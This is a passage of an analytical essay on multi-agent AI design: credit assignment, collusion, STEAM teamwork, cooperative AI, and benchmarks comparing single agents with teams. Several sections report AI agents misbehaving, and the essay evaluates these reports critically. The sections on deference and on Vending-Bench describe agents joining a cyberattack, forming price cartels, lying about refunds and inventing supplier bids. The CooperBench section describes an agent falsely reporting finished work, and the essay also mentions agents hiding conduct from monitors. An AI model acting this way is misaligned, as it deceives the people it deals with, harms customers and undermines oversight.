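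Researchers have started to do this for small teams. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains agents in complementary roles, such as a "thinker" that proposes reasoning and a "solver" that gives the final answer. It removes one agent's contribution, keeps the other agents fixed, and measures how the result changes. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) goes further for tasks in which the written record contains everything that affects what happens next. A developer can restart the team from any point in the record and let everything after that point change. This may work for discussions, but not for teams whose actions have already had effects outside the record, such as emailing customers.

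Another obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that judging each message by what would have happened without it takes more computation as the record gets longer and the number of messages grows. Crediting whole agents instead of single messages takes less computation but gives each agent less guidance.

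### Whether language-model agents follow payoffs

The theory assumes agents pursue the rewards the designer gives them, but language-model agents also respond to their instructions, their assigned roles and the wording of the problem. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four small models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. In 12 of these, the payoffs favoured an equilibrium in which the industrialist polluted and nobody tried to stop it.

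Agents with role descriptions almost never reached that equilibrium, even when they could see every payoff. When agents could see the payoffs but had no role descriptions, the two Qwen models reached it 65% to 90% of the time, while the other two models still didn't. A designer who relied on payoffs alone would have predicted most of these results wrongly.

Newer models follow stated payoffs more closely, at least in simple games. Tewolde and colleagues told their models to maximise their own points, and the recent ones nearly always defected without any support for cooperation. Stating payoffs can also make agents more selfish. When *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added numerical payoffs to realistic scenarios, 14 models on average chose the self-interested equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often, and the best option for the group 10.6 points less often. A designer who adds a small charge to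 a prompt could therefore lead an agent that would have cooperated to weigh its own payoff instead.

A reward used in training changes the model's behavior directly, whereas a charge described in a prompt works only if the model gives it enough weight against everything else it reads. This objection is therefore weaker for difference rewards, which are mainly a training method, than for payments that an agent only reads about.

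### Collusion

Rules that work for a single round can fail when the same agents meet every day. Suppose the agents bidding for slots at bay A come back each morning. They could take turns reporting low values to keep the payments low. If one agent broke the pattern, the others could punish it by bidding high against it for the next month. An honest report is still the best choice on any one morning, but an agent that expects punishment may prefer to go along with the others.

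Repetition supports collusion in the same way that it supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so a designer can't easily encourage cooperation without risking collusion. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents may cooperate with each other at everyone else's expense, and language-model agents have colluded on prices in simulated markets.

Changing which agents interact may make collusion harder. In experiments, agents cooperated much less when their partners changed every round, even though they could look up each new partner's past behaviour. An auctioneer could therefore make a pattern of low bids harder to sustain by rotating the bidders and keeping past bids secret. In a yard where agents also need to help each other with jammed doors, the same secrecy would probably make them less willing to help.

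## The case for building cooperation into each agent

Suppose the slot keeper in the yard tells all ten delivery agents to wait for a slot, and then crashes. Every agent follows its rules, and all ten wait forever. The designer can add a rule for a crashed keeper, but the keeper's messages may then get lost while it is still running, or a lorry may block the lane to a bay that it lists as free. People who want to build cooperation into the agents argue that no plan covers every contingency, so each agent has to know what being on a team involves, including its obligations to the others when the plan fails.

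### The helicopter pilots

Milind Tambe, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, encountered this problem in 1995 and 1996 while building simulated helicopter pilots for military training. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes companies of up to eight attack helicopters, each flown by its own program. A company had to fly out together, wait while one or two scouts checked the battle position, then attack and return.

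At first the developers gave the pilots ready-made coordination plans, such as a rule that a scout reports when it has finished. This worked with two or three pilots. As the companies grew and the missions became more complex, the pilots began to fail in ways nobody had expected:

- A commander broke off from the enemy and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position.
- A lone scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report.
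- One pilot processed its orders early and set off while its teammates were still at base.
- The orders left out the scouting job, so the company stopped at the holding point and stayed there.
- Every helicopter ran out of ammunition, and the company didn't conclude that its mission was over.

These failures are easy to fix afterwards, but the developers had to see each one before they could write a plan for it, new ones kept appearing, and the fixes were hard to reuse in other systems. Tambe traced much of the trouble to the way the pilots stored their tasks. Each pilot had a list of its own activities that didn't mark which ones the whole company was doing together, so it couldn't work out its responsibilities to the team.

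### Joint intentions

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had already developed a theory of what acting together requires. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts a convoy, whose drivers are a team, with ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate through signs and the rules of the road without being one.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990), an earlier paper, shows why good individual intentions aren't enough. Its example is one driver leading another until the second knows the way home. Suppose each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. If the leader realises that he doesn't know the way after all, nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. The convoy can break up even if the leader does know the way. The follower may mistake an ordinary turn for a sign that the leader has given up, or may have car trouble but be afraid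 to pull over in case the leader thinks the follower now knows the way.

What the drivers need is a joint commitment. Members of a team are jointly committed to a goal if they meet three conditions:

1. They mutually believe that they haven't reached the goal yet.
2. They mutually believe that they all want to reach it.
3. Until they mutually believe that the goal is reached, impossible or pointless, they mutually believe that each member either still wants to reach it or has privately learned that one of these is true and intends to make it known to the rest.

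Mutual belief means that every member believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on. The 1990 paper explicitly states the duty to inform only for goals that are reached or impossible, and Tambe's version adds goals that have become pointless. A joint intention is a joint commitment to carry out an action, with all members mutually believing throughout that they are doing it.

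The third condition keeps the drivers together. A driver who learns that the goal is impossible has to give it up, but he doesn't leave right away, because he now has the goal of telling the other driver. A follower who recognises his own street signals before he turns off. Until then the leader keeps leading, even if he suspects that the follower knows the way, because he can count on being told if he is wasting his time. There would be no convoy if both drivers quit at the first doubt, even though quitting might look safer to each of them. Levesque and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma.

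The theory requires team members to share a mutual belief that each of them is committed. If one member suspects that another isn't, the joint commitment fails, so the theory suits agents with one owner better than it suits rivals. It also assumes that members can always reach mutual belief eventually. But over an unreliable radio, the sender can't be sure a message arrived, and the receiver can't be sure that the sender knows it did. Theorists have since argued that joint action doesn't need full mutual belief, and working systems have to operate without it in any case.

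A rival theory, SharedPlans, builds teamwork out of individual intentions instead of a joint one. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) uses the example of two cooks. Kate makes an appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make dessert together. They have to agree on an outline of the meal, which can be incomplete at first. Each intends to do their own part and also intends that the other succeeds, so Dan won't take the only pan when Kate needs it. Neither has to know the other's recipe, though both must know how they will make the dessert. Under SharedPlans, an agent has to work out for itself that a report is needed, for example because its partner can't start the next step without one. Under joint intentions, the agent has a duty to report from the outset, which takes less reasoning but covers fewer cases. A scout with a joint intention must announce that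 it has finished scouting, while one with a SharedPlan would also have a reason to pass on where the enemy is.

### STEAM

Tambe based a program called STEAM mainly on the theory of joint intentions, but took from SharedPlans the idea that a team commits to each step of a job as well as to the final goal. The developer marks which activities belong to the team, and 283 general rules handle most of the coordination.

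Before a team activity starts, the leader announces it and repeats the announcement until every member has confirmed, so no pilot can set off alone. Before ending an activity, a pilot has to tell the others why and give them any information they need for the next step. For example, a pilot that spots an enemy tank on the route reports that the company can't continue that way and gives the tank's position.

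During an activity, the pilots check whether the team can still succeed. The developer specifies whether the activity needs every role, as scouting does, or only some of them, and whether one role depends on another. When a vital role fails, the pilots look for a substitute that has the right abilities and isn't already doing something equally vital. The substitute announces the change and drops its old duties. In the case where the orders left out the scouting job, another group of pilots takes it on. If a lone scout crashes and has no replacement, the company agrees that the mission has failed and flies home.

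Constant reporting would swamp the radio, so a pilot has to decide whether a message is worth sending. It sends one if

τM > C,

where τ is the probability that the team doesn't already know the news, M is the cost to the team if members act on different beliefs, and C is the cost of the message. In good visibility, a pilot doesn't announce that the company has passed a landmark, since everyone can probably see it and little depends on it. It does announce an enemy tank. The others have probably seen that too, but the cost of being wrong is much higher.

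The same calculation works in the yard. Say an agent finds the lane to bay A blocked. Telling the others takes up 2 minutes of the group's time, and if they don't know, they will waste 30. If there is a 10% chance that they don't know, silence costs 3 minutes on average, so the agent should speak. At 5% it costs 1.5 minutes, and the agent should keep quiet. An agent that isn't sure the lane is blocked also has to allow for false alarms. If δ is the probability that it is right and F is the cost of a false alarm, the test becomes

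δτM > C + (1 − δ)F.

Tambe compared pilots that used this test with "cautious" pilots, which always communicated, and "reckless" pilots, which communicated only when the stakes were very high. The cautious teams completed their missions but sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages, and with more than six attack helicopters their simulation could no longer run in real time. The reckless attack team got stuck on its way to the battle position. In a second kind of mission, escorting transport helicopters, a reckless team managed with one or two messages but performed badly when the transports arrived late.

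The general rules also carried over at least partly to new tasks. The transport mission reused all 283 rules, but a simulated soccer team used only 110, in part because the players often couldn't tell when a teammate had failed.

STEAM is good evidence that a modest set of general rules can replace many special ones. It is less certain that the pilot agents flew better missions, because Tambe relied on favourable reviews from expert pilots in about ten exercises and on the fact that the earlier failures had mostly stopped. Developers still had to define the roles and estimate how harmful each kind of mistake would be. The agents also all shared the goal of completing the mission, and they followed the leader if they disagreed about what to do next.

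### The cooperative AI agenda

Agents with different owners can't always settle matters that way. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out a research programme for agents whose interests only partly overlap, and named four abilities that such agents need:

- Understanding: an agent has to grasp what others believe, want and can do. A delivery agent might realise that one carrying fish is in more of a hurry than one carrying bricks.
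- Communication: agents need a shared language, and ways to overcome mistrust and deception.
- Commitment: an agent has to be able to make promises that it won't gain by breaking later.
- Institutions: agents need norms or formal rules that support cooperation, and have to be able to work within them.

The last two overlap with contracts and organisational rules, so this agenda doesn't depend on the agents' character alone. It also carries risks, because agents that cooperate well can use that skill to shut others out, and some of the abilities involved are close to those needed for coercion.

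STEAM's developers wrote its rules by hand, but a language model can learn habits of teamwork from rewards. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) that developers have publicly described only one kind of team training for their leading models. In this subagent training, a model learns to do pieces of work for an orchestrator, the agent that divides up the job. Developers have a clear commercial reason for it. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 alongside a feature that plans a task, runs hundreds of subagents and checks their work.

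### Deference to other agents

Training a model to be a good subordinate may teach it to follow other agents too readily. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently coordinated in a cyberattack on another company. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes subagent training was an important reason its agents deferred to one another. Some reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were doing so.

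This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one company's account of one incident. The agents that joined in had probably already been looking for ways to cheat on their task, so the others' example may have given them an excuse to cheat more than a motive. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that refused fewer requests. Outside investigations were still under way in August. A stronger test would compare otherwise identical models with and without subagent training, and count how often each abandons its task for one that a peer suggests.

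Deference would matter less if agents had to compete for credit, but Anderson expects competition to cause other problems. Agents rewarded for their share of a result could gain by exaggerating what they did, or by hiding their work so that teammates can't build on it. A difference reward wouldn't help if the developer relied on the agents' own accounts of their work, because training would favour agents that write flattering reports.

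### Vending-Bench Arena

The best-documented side effects come from competition. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a vending machine business and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run competing businesses and can message and trade with each other.

Claude Opus 4.7 had received training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. In these simulations it formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. Anthropic concluded that the training had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other bad behaviour, and left it out of the next model, Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that testers found no deception or power-seeking by Opus 4.8. However, it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7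 had, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. In the Arena it lost to both Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

This suggests a direct trade-off between honesty and resistance to exploitation but doesn't establish one. Anthropic removed both kinds of training at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Opus 4.8 also used about five times as many reasoning tokens, which filled its memory faster, and it did much better at a lower reasoning setting. Anderson's claim that the bad behaviours disappeared when Anthropic removed the training is too strong. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, so the training can't have been the only cause of the cartels.

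The improvement also didn't last. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June 2026, reports that deceptive tactics returned in Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5. It told a supplier about a cheaper quote that didn't exist, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, which followed in July, set a record on the benchmark while inventing supplier bids and ignoring refunds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit of behaviour. It is unclear whether either model received training like Opus 4.7's.

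### Cooperation, collusion and conflict

Training models to keep their promises would also make their cartels more stable, since a cartel is a form of cooperation at customers' expense. Vending Times (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the simulation, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi. These counts are a poor ranking of trustworthiness, because breaking an agreement can benefit customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, proposed a minimum price and then sold drinks below it.

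Developers want agents that a stranger can't cheat or talk out of their task. But an agent that sticks to its task too firmly may be harder for people to correct, and agents with conflicting orders have sabotaged each other's work. Anderson thinks researchers are far from understanding how to balance these aims. Using a second model to penalise bad conduct during training may not help, because agents can learn to hide that conduct from it.

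Supporters of built-in cooperation can reasonably reply that being a good teammate is different from obeying an orchestrator or beating competitors. A STEAM pilot knows which team it belongs to and what would end the mission. An agent with the same knowledge would have less reason to follow any peer that messages it. But this helps only if someone else has chosen the goal well. A group of agents that cheat together can meet every condition for a joint commitment, because the theory doesn't limit what a team may do to outsiders. Those limits have to come from elsewhere, such as organisational rules or the agents' own values.

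Supporters can also argue that an agent can be both honest and tough. In *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a review of that model, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that keeping a model naive is no long-term solution, and that it has to learn how deceivers operate without becoming a deceiver itself. Anthropic has said it is working on such training. GPT-5.5 is some evidence that honesty and toughness are compatible, since it beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting real prices to suppliers and paying every refund, although it did join price cartels. Opus 5's conduct suggests that the problem was still unsolved in the summer of 2026.

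An agent's reasons for behaving well matter too. The main attraction of building cooperation into agents is that it should work where no barrier or payment applies, but an agent that avoids cartels only when it expects a penalty still needs someone to impose one. When Opus 4.8 turned down a chance to collude, Andon Labs found that it seemed worried about the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. Neither explanation is conclusive, because the models often realise they are in a simulation.

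## The case for using one agent unless a group earns its cost

The delivery agents need slots, charges or rules of teamwork because each picks its own bay. If one firm owns all ten vehicles, it could have a single program send five to each bay. A single decision-maker has nobody to crowd, copy or wait for. People who prefer this option think a designer should start with one agent and add others only if the improvement outweighs the extra work of coordinating them.

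This advice is older than language models. In *Pitfalls of Agent-Oriented Development*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1998) listed mistakes they had seen in a decade of building multi-agent systems. One was using too many agents, which they said often means more than ten. The behaviour of a large group can be so hard to predict that engineers have to run it repeatedly to find out what it does. Wooldridge and Jennings recommended few channels of communication and very simple protocols, such as a request followed by a reply. If designs with and without agents seemed likely to work equally well, they preferred the one without, because engineers would understand it better. Edmonds and Bryson considered the limits on size and communication too restrictive.

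Wooldridge and Jennings also warned against using too few agents. A program that does everything breaks the usual engineering rule that each module should have one clear function, and it can't work on several things at once. A badly designed group may also work on only one thing at a time, if each agent has to wait for the one before it to finish.

### The arithmetic of coordination

If every agent in a group of n can talk to every other, the number of links is

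n(n − 1)/2.

Ten agents have 45 possible links between them and eighty have 3,160, so a group eight times as large has about seventy times as many links to design and debug. A designer can avoid most of them by routing all messages through one coordinator, which takes one fewer link than there are agents, or 79 for eighty agents. But the coordinator can become a bottleneck, and if it crashes, the whole group may stop, as the delivery agents did without their slot keeper.

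Handoffs between agents can also lose information. Suppose a job passes from agent to agent ten times, and each handoff has a 95% chance of preserving everything the next agent needs. If failures are independent and nobody repairs them, the probability that all ten handoffs succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With twenty handoffs, it is about 36%. If a check at each handoff caught and fixed half of the failures, the chance of all ten succeeding would rise to about 78%. A single agent makes mistakes too, but it doesn't have to explain its work to another agent.

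### Split context

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made a well-known case against groups of language-model agents in 2025. Its co-founder Walden Yan explained the reasoning in an interview, *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). Suppose a main agent has to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes, and it asks one subagent for the background and another for the bird. Each subagent knows only what the main agent told it, so the background comes back looking like a Mario game and the bird looks as if it belongs in a different game.

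Yan argues that giving subagents more context, including the files the main agent has read and the user's answers, isn't enough if they work in parallel. Most work involves decisions that nobody states, such as which style or software library to use, and agents that can't see each other's work will make incompatible ones. Having them work one after another, each with the full record so far, is more reliable but close to using one agent. On long tasks, the record outgrows the model's context window. Cognition trained a separate model to pick out what to keep, but Yan says this is worth the effort only for some companies.

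Splitting information among agents can lead to worse decisions even when they are free to discuss it. In the Anthropic experiment where agents had all the necessary facts between them but often voted for the wrong option, a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of four chose correctly about 85% of the time when running on Claude Mythos 5, and 17% to 36% of the time on the other models.

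*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem in programming, with 652 tasks that each involve adding two features to the same open-source software. Either one agent adds both features, or two agents add one each. The two agents can message each other, but they work on separate copies of the code and can't see each other's. The researchers then merge the copies and test both features. The features are compatible, but they usually affect the same parts of the code, so the agents have to agree on how to fit them together.

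Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent doing all the work. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, the success rate was 68.6% with two agents, 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The rate should fall somewhat if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If each agent succeeded independently 83% of the time, which would give the 68.6% for pairs, three agents would all succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual results for three and four agents were well below that, so the agents were probably interfering with each other.

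Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, which reduced conflicts between their edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. They often agreed on which lines each would change without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code didn't contain the check, and its partner had no way to verify the report. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand and attributed 42% to agents that knew their partner's plan but ignored it, 32% to broken or uncheckable promises, and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

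These results support Yan's argument, but the conditions were unusually hard. The researchers chose features that would conflict, and letting the agents read each other's code would probably have prevented some of the failures. Starting with a plan also seemed to help. Edits conflicted in 29% of cases when an agent's opening message contained a plan, compared with 52% when it didn't.

### What goes wrong in existing teams

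Mert Cemri and colleagues looked at failures across a wider range of systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They created a classification called MAST, with 14 types of failure. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it covers 1,642 traces, which are records of what the agents did and wrote, from seven frameworks. The failures fall into three classes:

- System design issues, such as agents that ignore their role or repeat finished steps, account for a little over 40%.
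- Misalignment between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring a teammate's input, accounts for about a third.
- Poor verification, such as stopping too early or not checking the result properly, accounts for a little over a fifth.

Human annotators agreed closely on how to classify failures, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model then labelled the full set.

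Many of the failures looked fixable, so the researchers redesigned ChatDev, which, like MetaGPT, organises agents as a software company. Clearer roles and a new structure raised its success rate on one set of programming tasks by about 15 percentage points, but it still failed more often than it succeeded. Cemri and colleagues conclude, in a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that better models won't be enough, because even a group of sophisticated individuals can fail badly in a flawed organisation.

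MAST is a useful checklist, but it doesn't show that one agent would have done better, since a lone agent can also repeat itself or stop too early. The mix of failures also depends on the type of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that Cemri and colleagues studied teams with a shared workspace and orchestrator. Some of the failures they found, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Other failures arise only when agents work for different people and hold private information.

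### One agent and a team on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, directly compared teams with single agents. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget for a team as for one agent. They tested four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, agents work separately, and the system combines their answers without checking them.
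- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralised team, agents debate as equals.
- In a hybrid team, agents have an orchestrator but can also talk to each other.

This made 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The table shows the average success rate of one agent and the relative change in that rate with the best and worst kinds of team.

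| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
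| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

The average change across all the tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%, but using a team made a very large difference to particular tasks. In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news about a merger while another went through regulatory filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could craft an object by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A team split this into separate jobs for researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although only the crafting needed an agent. The extra messages used up a budget that the agents needed for planning. A single agent took about 7 turns per task on average, compared with 28 for a centralised team and 44 for a hybrid one.

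Kim and colleagues also advise against adding agents when one agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks, because the others will probably make the results worse. Their full statistical model, which also considers factors such as the number of tools, picked the best of the five designs for 87% of the combinations they held back for testing, compared with 20% for guessing.

The 45% threshold is tentative. The effect behind it weakens once the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues describe it as a directional pattern, not a confirmed result. The office tasks are an exception, since single agents succeeded 63% of the time and decentralised teams still did slightly better. Whether the work divides into separate parts seems to be a better guide. Teams did very well on the financial tasks and very badly on the Minecraft tasks, although the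 two had almost the same complexity score.

The same research also found that errors grew 17-fold in independent teams but only about 4-fold in centralised ones. These figures need careful reading because they estimate the extra work that errors caused, based on the agents' traces. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for a single agent.

Lin (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, found a similar lack of benefit with GPT-4.1, an older model, on ten benchmarks. At most one of six multi-agent designs beat a single agent under the same conditions. The other five scored 2.6 to 11.3 percentage points lower and gave worse value for money.

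Giving a single agent and a team the same computing budget isolates the effect of organisation, but it also removes one of the main reasons for using a team, which is to put more computing into a problem than one agent can use well.

### Research and bug hunting

Anthropic's research system, which it described in 2025, uses that advantage. A lead agent plans an investigation and sends subagents to search for different information at the same time. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in the forum post *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*, the system did 90.2% better than a single agent on Anthropic's own research test. But Anthropic also found that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from how the agents were organised and how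 much from using nearly four times the tokens.

Research also avoids the conflicts that worried Cognition. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* points out that research subagents work on different questions and don't change a shared environment, whereas coding agents can make conflicting edits. Anthropic and Cognition could both be right about the tasks they had in mind.

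In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether agents that search in parallel gain anything by talking to each other. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents, each assigned a part of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

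That works out at about 100,000 tokens per flaw for the coordinating agents and 310,000 for the independent ones. But the independent agents had to stay within the core code, while the coordinating agents could search anywhere and found roughly half of their flaws outside the core. Anthropic considers the number of tokens per flaw comparable within the core code. Much of the coordinating agents' advantage may therefore have come from the freedom to choose where to look, which a designer could also give to independent agents.

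Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the coordinating agents missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Using both methods would find more than either alone. The coordinating agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which Anthropic expects to matter more in future. Both methods used many agents, so the experiment is evidence about coordination, not about whether one agent would have been enough. The task also suited a group, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the other agents' work. Coordination was much harder when Anthropic had agents build a game together.

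### Coding teams in 2026

Cognition partly changed its mind in 2026, announcing that a narrower class of multi-agent system now works, in which several agents contribute their thinking but only one at a time changes the code. ZenML's *Multi agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* dates this change to April and reports that Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of proposed changes, 58% of them severe. A reviewer doesn't edit the code, so its decisions can't clash with the writer's in the way Yan described.

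Tests on newer models suggest that teams can help with coding, but the gain is usually small for the price. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on a coding benchmark, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium and maximum reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Their scores differed by a statistically significant amount in only one of the four comparisons, GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. Vals AI suggests that developers also consider having one agent reason for longer.

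Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, helps explain where the gains come from. The agents had to build whole programs from a specification. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. They helped more on hard tasks, for three apparent reasons:

- Teams checked their work more. With GPT-5.6 Sol, telling a single agent in one sentence to try out a working reference program first achieved most of the same gain for much less money.
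- Subagents started with an empty context. A single agent that periodically began a new session also made faster early progress than one that kept adding to the same conversation.
- Teams wrote more modular code, with more files and shorter functions.

A designer can therefore get at least some of the benefit of a team without using one. These are also fairer tests of current practice than CooperBench, because a main agent decides how to divide the work and combines the results.

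### Tasks that suit a group

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* advises developers to start with a single agent. The company has seen developers create separate agents for planning, carrying out, reviewing and revising the same work. These systems lost context at every handoff and used more tokens for coordination than for the work itself.

Dividing a job by stage like this often works badly because each stage depends on what happened in the one before. A group is much more promising when agents can do their parts without knowing much about each other's work, as when they read different financial filings or search different code for flaws. The case for a group is also stronger when the agents mostly read and only one of them writes, or when the material doesn't fit in one context window. An easy and reliable way to check results matters too, because without one someone has to sort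 through more work that may be wrong.

Before forming a team, it makes sense to try cheaper remedies on one agent, such as more reasoning effort, a reminder to check its work or a fresh session. If the agent still fails often, the designer can test whether a team improves the results enough to justify several times the cost. A team may also behave less ethically than one agent would.

Even when a group helps, making it bigger may not. In one test by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams running on the small model Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent in its application-building tasks was lowest with about eight agents, although total token use kept rising as the team grew. These numbers probably depend heavily on the model and the task, so it is better to test several sizes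 than to adopt either number.

Sometimes a designer has to use a group. A system may need copies of a program in several places so that it keeps working if one is lost. Agents may also belong to different people who don't want to share their information or give up control. If ten rival firms own the vehicles in the yard, a single program could still send five to each bay, but each firm would have to trust whoever runs it.

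## Can a group's behaviour be known before it is built?

People who start by specifying how the agents will cooperate think that much of a group's behaviour can be predicted from its roles and rules. Others start by simulating the group. They think the only way to find out how it will behave is to run it, and they can point to two mathematical proofs.

### The undecidability argument

Edmonds and Bryson use the halting problem to argue against relying on design alone. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can always work out whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. From this, they conclude that there is no general procedure for turning a specification into a program that meets it, or for checking whether a program meets a specification.

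Both proofs start from a smaller problem. We number all possible programs and inputs, pick a limit such as 1,000, and ask which of the first 1,000 programs halt on which of the first 1,000 inputs. The answer is a table with a million entries, each yes or no. Some program contains the correct table, because a programmer can write any finite table into a program. The correct table is easy to specify, because an entry is "yes" exactly when its program halts on its input, but it may be very hard to find.

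If a procedure could turn any specification into a program, it could also be used to learn whether program 812 halts on input 95. One could give it the specification for a limit of 812, run the program it produced and look up the answer. The same method would work for every program and input, but Turing proved that no method can. A general checking procedure would lead to the same contradiction, because there are finitely many tables of any given size and one could check them one by one until a table met the specification.

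The problem remains even when the agents are very simple. Edmonds and Bryson describe a group whose agents only pass tokens and check whether an agent has none. Each agent gains one token per time step and has a fixed set of plans. In each plan, the agent gives single tokens to particular agents and then runs one test, such as "if agent 4 has no tokens, use plan 2 next, otherwise use plan 7".

This group can compute anything a Turing machine can, and therefore anything any computer can. In the proof, a separate agent represents each number the computation stores. To add one to a number, its agent keeps the token it has just gained, while the others give theirs to a spare agent, the dump. To subtract one, the agent gives the dump two tokens. The tests for zero determine which instruction comes next, and these operations are enough to build any program. No general procedure can therefore determine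 from the agents' plans whether, say, agent 4 will ever run out of tokens.

Edmonds and Bryson overstate this slightly when they apply it to every way of dividing such groups into two classes. The theorem they use covers only questions about what a group computes. It does not cover whether a group has more than five agents, for example, which is easy to check.

### Why finite models escape it

The agents in this example can hold any number of tokens, and the proof depends on that. If no agent could hold more than 100, the group would have a finite number of states, and a program could follow every move between states to find out for certain whether agent 4 ever runs out.

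The specification has to be simple too. In the proof about checking, the programs are only finite tables, and the difficulty arises because the specification refers to how arbitrary other programs behave. A rule that at most five agents hold a slot at bay A avoids this difficulty, because a checker can tell whether the rule holds in any state of the yard by looking at that state alone.

The proofs also rule out only a procedure that works in every case, so designers may still be able to prove that one particular system is safe. Edmonds and Bryson accept that formal specification works well for relatively simple, static systems, but they think such systems are becoming rare. The disagreement is therefore about whether designers can keep the important parts of a system simple enough to check.

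### What a coalition can guarantee

In model checking, a designer describes a system as a finite set of states and moves, and a program searches it for violations of a property. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a leading language for stating such properties of multi-agent systems. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman set it out in full in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002).

Earlier logics let a designer state that something happens in every possible future, or in at least one. ATL also lets a designer state what some of the agents can bring about whatever the others do. Alur and colleagues give the example of a processor that needs access to shared memory. Engineers using an earlier logic had required only that the processor could always get access if all the processors cooperated, but with ATL they could require that it can get access no matter what the others do.

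Here is an ATL formula for the yard, where n_A is the number of agents at bay A:

⟨⟨1, 2, 3, 4, 5⟩⟩ □ (n_A ≤ 5)

The box means "always", and the double brackets mean that the agents inside them have a strategy that works whatever the other agents do. So the formula means that agents 1 to 5 can guarantee that bay A never holds more than five agents. If the yard starts empty, this is true even without a barrier, because those five can all use bay B. With only agents 1 to 4 in the brackets, the formula would be false, because the other six could all go to bay A.

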